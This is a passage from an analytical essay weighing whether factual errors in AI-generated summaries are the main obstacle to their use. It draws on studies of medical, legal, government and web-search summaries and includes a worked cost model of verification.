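The reported time savings also depend on how much checking doctors choose to do. In a pilot at a Dutch hospital, 86.9% of users said that generated discharge summaries saved them time. Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, caution that the actual time is hard to measure. Yesil (2026), in *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue*, reports that pre-drafted notes saved barely three minutes each and came with a meaningful reduction in burnout. Checking a dozen claims at 15 seconds each would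 take up those three minutes.

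## The argument that factual inconsistency is the central obstacle to use

A summary saves no time if checking it takes as long as reading the source. This is the core of the argument that factual inconsistency is the main obstacle to using abstractive summarizers.

Maynez and colleagues made the best-known statement of this view in 2020, when they concluded that unsupported content was a critical challenge for abstractive summarization, "perhaps the most critical". Other papers of the time discussed practical use more directly. Wang and colleagues wrote that frequent inconsistencies limited the practical applications of such models, and *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) described a threat to their "credibility and usability". Kryściński and colleagues had gone further in 2019, writing that such frequent errors made summaries virtually useless. In 2026, Liu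 and colleagues still describe the grounding of every claim as a central concern.

These statements differ in scope. Maynez and colleagues ranked a problem for people who build models, and they did not study readers. They also accept additions that are true and improve the summary, so the problem they call critical does not include all unsupported content.

The papers mostly go straight from an error rate to doubts about use. The missing steps can be filled in as follows:

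1. A summary is useful because it spares people from reading the source.
2. Some summaries contain errors with serious consequences.
3. Nothing in a summary shows whether it is one of them.
4. No cheap check finds the errors reliably.
5. Where errors matter, the reader therefore has to go back to the source, and the saving is lost.

Lawyers debate a version of this argument called the "verification-value paradox". According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer who does not know how often a tool fails at a particular task must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner's reply in Slaw, objects that the paradox is not based on new empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI for the parts of a case where it helps. A lawyer without error rates cannot know what is safe to skip, but whether checking cancels out what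 the tool saves depends on the task.

### Summaries that help readers choose what to read

Some readers use a summary in addition to the source. A researcher who skims 50 summaries to pick five papers will read those five anyway, so an error usually does no more harm than leading the researcher to open the wrong paper or miss a useful one. In the Home Office pilot, caseworkers described the summary as a refresher on a case. The 1998 paper *Automatic summarising* argued that a summary's purpose determines what makes it useful, and that even limited technology could help if researchers chose the tasks carefully.

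People who search the web seldom use summaries this way. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants followed a link inside an AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session on the page in 26% of visits when it had a summary and 16% when it didn't.

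The comparison is imperfect because summaries appear more often for questions and long queries, which people may be able to answer without opening a page. But these readers rarely went from the summary to its sources, and the 1% figure for this does not depend on the comparison.

### Errors in human summaries

If people make as many errors as models do, the errors are no reason to prefer a human summary. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, compared human summaries with those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and older specialized models. For each of five tasks, they collected 50 sources newer than the GPT models' training data. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs and consistently preferred the GPT models' summaries to those by human writers and the older models.

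Annotators then counted the sentences with unsupported content in the GPT-4 and human summaries.

| | One news article | Several news articles | News in another language | Dialogue | Program code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 43 |
| Human references | 13 | 62 | 15 | 15 | 46 | 151 |

Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. But more than 70% of the errors in the human-written summaries came from two of the five tasks, and most of those were extrinsic, meaning that they added information missing from the source text. These summaries came from the same kinds of websites as the older datasets, so their writers had probably used information from outside the text that the annotators saw, and nobody checked whether the added information was true.

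Counting only intrinsic errors is fairer to the human writers. Pu and colleagues' percentages work out to about 44 sentences with intrinsic errors in the human summaries and 26 in GPT-4's. GPT-4 still did better, but by much less than when all errors are counted. These counts also depend on how many sentences each writer produced.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, with newer models and a larger study. Their sources were Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded research talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. They compared the human reference summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. For each of 1,820 sources, three online workers rated all six summaries without knowing who had written them. Of the 787 people who took the qualification test for this work, 167 passed.

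The workers ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Human summaries scored higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. This may partly explain the conflict with the 2023 study, whose annotators gave one overall preference and may have rewarded fluent writing.

Liu and colleagues also checked the summaries with four automatic methods, each of which splits a summary into claims. Human summaries scored higher on average when the methods could use both the source and the web. With only the source, the result changed for one dataset, in which the human summaries are news articles about scientific papers.

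| Average score, source only | Human | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| News about scientific papers | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| Groups of news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Research talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EU laws | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

Science journalists often explain a finding with background that the paper leaves out, which a source-only check counts as unsupported even if it is true. The human score for science news recovered when the check could also use the web, so the science writers were less faithful to the source than the models but no less accurate. On the other four datasets, human summaries scored better than the models' on both checks.

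The most direct comparison used 120 new summaries that online workers wrote without AI, following the same instructions as the models and taking up to two hours for each. On every dataset, these summaries had a wider lead over the models in faithfulness and informativeness than the original references did. For the science papers, the lead in faithfulness also grew with the length of the source, from 0.26 points out of 5 for the shortest third to 0.57 for the longest third, where a summary can save the most reading.

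Human summaries can also be unreliable. By the source-only scores, roughly 15% to 31% of the claims in human summaries lacked support, compared with 20% to 28% in the models' summaries. GPT-5.4 did the checking and will have wrongly marked some claims as unsupported. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI-written summary higher overall than the clinician-written one in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician-written summary had a significant omission.

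Human error therefore weakens the argument but does not defeat it. The case against a summarizer depends on how many more errors it causes than the alternative would, and for a caseworker or a lawyer the alternative is often reading the source rather than a colleague's summary.

### Signs of an error and ways to find it

A summarizer's errors could be easier to find if it gave a confidence rating for each claim. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested this with four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. For summaries of long company filings, a correct item had a higher rating than an incorrect one only about 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Ahuja scored these summaries by whether the quoted passages occurred in the filing, so the test would have missed a wrong claim attached to a genuine quote.

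Across all the tasks, requiring citations and stated confidence cut the share of output that a person had to review from 100% to 49%. The errors left after review stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 setups. The 49% average includes easier work, such as copying fixed details from a document, and it probably does not apply to summaries, because their confidence scores were so uninformative. Ahuja concludes that the effort of checking may limit the use of AI more than the frequency of errors.

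Links to the source have worked better. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed patients and other readers medical notes beside GPT-4 summaries. In one version, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. On questions that readers could answer correctly only by noticing that the summary and the note disagreed, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% without links to 70% with them, and readers answered faster. For summaries that doctors had already verified, the rise from 75% to 90% was not statistically significant.

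Only 20 people completed the study, so the first result means about 5 correct answers out of 40 without links, compared with 28 out of 40 with them. A difference of this size is still hard to attribute to chance. The score without links was strikingly low given that these readers had the full note. But the researchers' questions directed them to the faulty passages, while a reader at work has to decide where to look.

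Verifying everything remained slow. Doctors took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct one summary of about 150 words, together with its links, against a note of about 300 words. The note takes only a minute or two to read, though a patient might not understand it. Of the 159 links the doctors reviewed, 129 were completely correct.

Detectors take even less effort to use, but the better ones of 2024 and 2025 were right only about 80% of the time on ordinary test material. So it is true that no easy check finds errors reliably, if "reliably" means finding nearly all of them. For many uses, a check that finds most errors may be enough, and a rough calculation shows when.

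### How costly an error can be

Let S be the minutes that a summary saves, p the chance that it contains an error, and C the average cost of an error in minutes, including the time other people spend putting it right. Using summaries without checking them pays on average if:

S > p × C

In the Home Office pilot, S was 23 minutes and specialists rejected 9% of the summaries, so p is 0.09. Unchecked use then saves time overall only if the average error wastes less than 23 / 0.09, or about 256 minutes.

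Now suppose that a check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of the errors. Both figures are assumptions, since the pilot measured neither. The summary now saves 8 minutes instead of 23, but only 1.8% of summaries still contain an error, and the limit rises to 8 / 0.018, or about 444 minutes. For a check that takes V minutes and catches a share d of the errors, the condition is:

S − V > p × (1 − d) × C

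| Assumed check | Minutes still saved | Summaries with an error left | Limit on the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 9% | 256 minutes |
| 15 minutes, catches 80% | 8 | 1.8% | 444 minutes |
| 15 minutes, catches 40% | 8 | 5.4% | 148 minutes |
| 5 minutes, catches 80% | 18 | 1.8% | 1,000 minutes |
| 23 minutes | 0 | Depends on the check | Nothing is saved |

A slow check that misses most errors is worse than no check, because it takes up most of the time the summary saves without removing much of the risk. Faster checking helps a great deal, and this is the argument for adding links to the source.

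Even the good 15-minute check is worth making only if an average error wastes between about 208 and 444 minutes. Below that range, the caseworker should use the summary unchecked, and above it, they should read the transcript instead.

A detector could do better than the 15-minute check. Suppose it correctly judges 84% of sound summaries and 84% of faulty ones, and caseworkers ignore any summary it flags and read the transcript as before. It would flag about 22% of the summaries. The average saving would fall to 18 minutes, 1.4% of cases would still involve a faulty summary, and the limit would be about 1,240 minutes. But the Home Office's 9% includes summaries with missing information, which such detectors are not built to find. If the detector caught only half of the faulty summaries, the limit would be about 414 minutes.

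These figures leave out the time it takes to correct an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when to hand work to AI, assumes that a worker who finds an error does the whole task again. In the pilot, the tool saved 23 minutes, or 32%, so reviewing a transcript without it took about 72 minutes. If every error caught by the 15-minute check led to a full review, the limit would fall from 444 minutes to about 157, below the limit for no check at all. Correcting one sentence would usually take much less time than a full review.

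They also assume that a caseworker without the tool makes no mistakes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes nearly the same calculation but counts only the errors a tool adds. If caseworkers who read the transcript themselves made a similar mistake in 4% of cases (an invented figure), the tool would add errors in 5% of cases, and the limit for unchecked use would rise from 256 to 460 minutes.

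The pilot's numbers are also uncertain, and the self-recorded 23 minutes already includes any checking the caseworkers did. If the 15% to 22% failure rates from the later sample of live summaries are right, the limit for unchecked use is only 105 to 153 minutes.

C is the hardest number to estimate. If one error in 40 causes 10,000 minutes of work and the others cause none, the average is 250 minutes and unchecked use appears worthwhile. An organization could observe dozens of harmless errors and conclude that C is close to zero. Some harms, such as sending a person back to danger, cannot sensibly be measured in minutes.

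A more faithful summarization model lowers p, but this may not reduce the number of errors that get through. In Lijo's model of checking, a careful worker stops when the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify more time. The worker reaches that point sooner with a more faithful summarizer, so the work gets faster but the same share of errors gets through. That share falls only when the summarizer becomes good enough to use without checking.

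Lijo gives an example in which an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that a tool is below that rate, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Workers who trust a tool too much don't check its output enough. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short company briefs. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment used no human reviewers, but people who rarely notice errors could plausibly make the same mistake.

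### Omission, selection, privacy and liability

An obstacle is central if removing it would make summaries usable where they are not now. Even if a model never added or distorted anything, a doctor who needs to know about every allergy would still have to read the record, because the summary might leave one out. The argument that errors cancel the time a summary saves therefore applies equally to omissions, and it is stronger in one respect, because source links do not reveal them.

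*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 written comments from 10 physicians on summaries inside a hospital record system. Most were positive, but when the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented content. The study suggests that omission may be the larger threat. Omissions also accounted for most of the potential harm in the two studies that scored it in medical summaries.

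One of the most worrying cases still involved unsupported content. A summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when it was moderate. A doctor relying on it might have chosen the wrong treatment. Omissions may be more common, but a false statement like this gives the reader specific, wrong information to act on.

A summary can also be faithful but not worth reading. In early 2024, Amazon Web Services tested Meta's Llama 2 for the Australian financial regulator, ASIC, on public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that five ASIC employees gave the model's summaries 47% of the available points and human summaries 81%. They found that the model's summaries contained incorrect information, but also that they left out points, included irrelevant material and made odd choices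 of emphasis. They thought the summaries could create more work, because they needed fact-checking and because the original submissions sometimes presented the information better.

The second reason does not involve errors. If a summary is harder to use than its source, S is zero or negative, and reducing p cannot help. The trial is weak evidence about current tools, since the model was dated when it was tested and the testers spent only a week adjusting it. Poor selection still occurs, however. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a 2026 trial of software that drafts notes from consultations, one doctor said the software had emphasized the more minor of several problems. In that trial, 47% of the staff surveyed reported invented content, though some clinicians considered the software's departures from what was said to be within acceptable limits.

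Privacy can prevent use however faithful a model's summaries are, as when a hospital may not send patient records to an outside company's model. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 52% of 201 physicians were concerned about whether AI systems could protect patients' privacy and data. The survey covered clinical AI in general, so its results cannot be used to rank privacy against errors in summaries. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals about AI in clinical documentation, lists both among its possible concerns, along with liability, missing policies, lack of training and poor integration with hospital software.

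Liability is an obstacle mainly because generated summaries may be wrong. If errors were rarer, doctors would worry less about being held legally responsible for them. Fewer errors would also reduce the need for doctors to review each summary before signing it, although an institution might keep requiring review long after errors had become rare.

Factual inconsistency is thus one of two main reasons why a careful reader has to return to the source, and omission is the other.

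### Wide use despite the errors

The evidence is against the claim if "obstacle" means something that prevents use. In Pew Research Center's data, 58% of the adults studied made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary, and summaries appeared for 18% of all searches. Many of these people had not asked for a summary, so the figures measure exposure more than choice. But the Home Office has put its tool into general use, and the hospital summarizer that the 10 physicians reviewed was being introduced nationally.

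Professionals may want a tool even when its benefit is hard to measure. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions about patient records with and without summaries. The summaries did not save a statistically significant amount of time, yet all the physicians said they were likely to use them in practice, and 87.5% expected to work faster with them. The study suggests that its questionnaire may have missed benefits that appear in daily work, where physicians return to the same record many times and are often interrupted.

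Some of the physicians disregarded the summaries entirely after noticing what they took to be minor inaccuracies. The argument held almost exactly for them, since a few errors made them distrust the whole summary and go back to the record.

The person who saves time by using a summary may not be the one harmed by its errors, so wide use does not show that the summaries' benefits outweigh that harm. A caseworker saves the 23 minutes, while the claimant suffers most of the harm from a wrong decision. An office that counts only its own staff's time will find the tool worthwhile at error rates the claimant would never accept.
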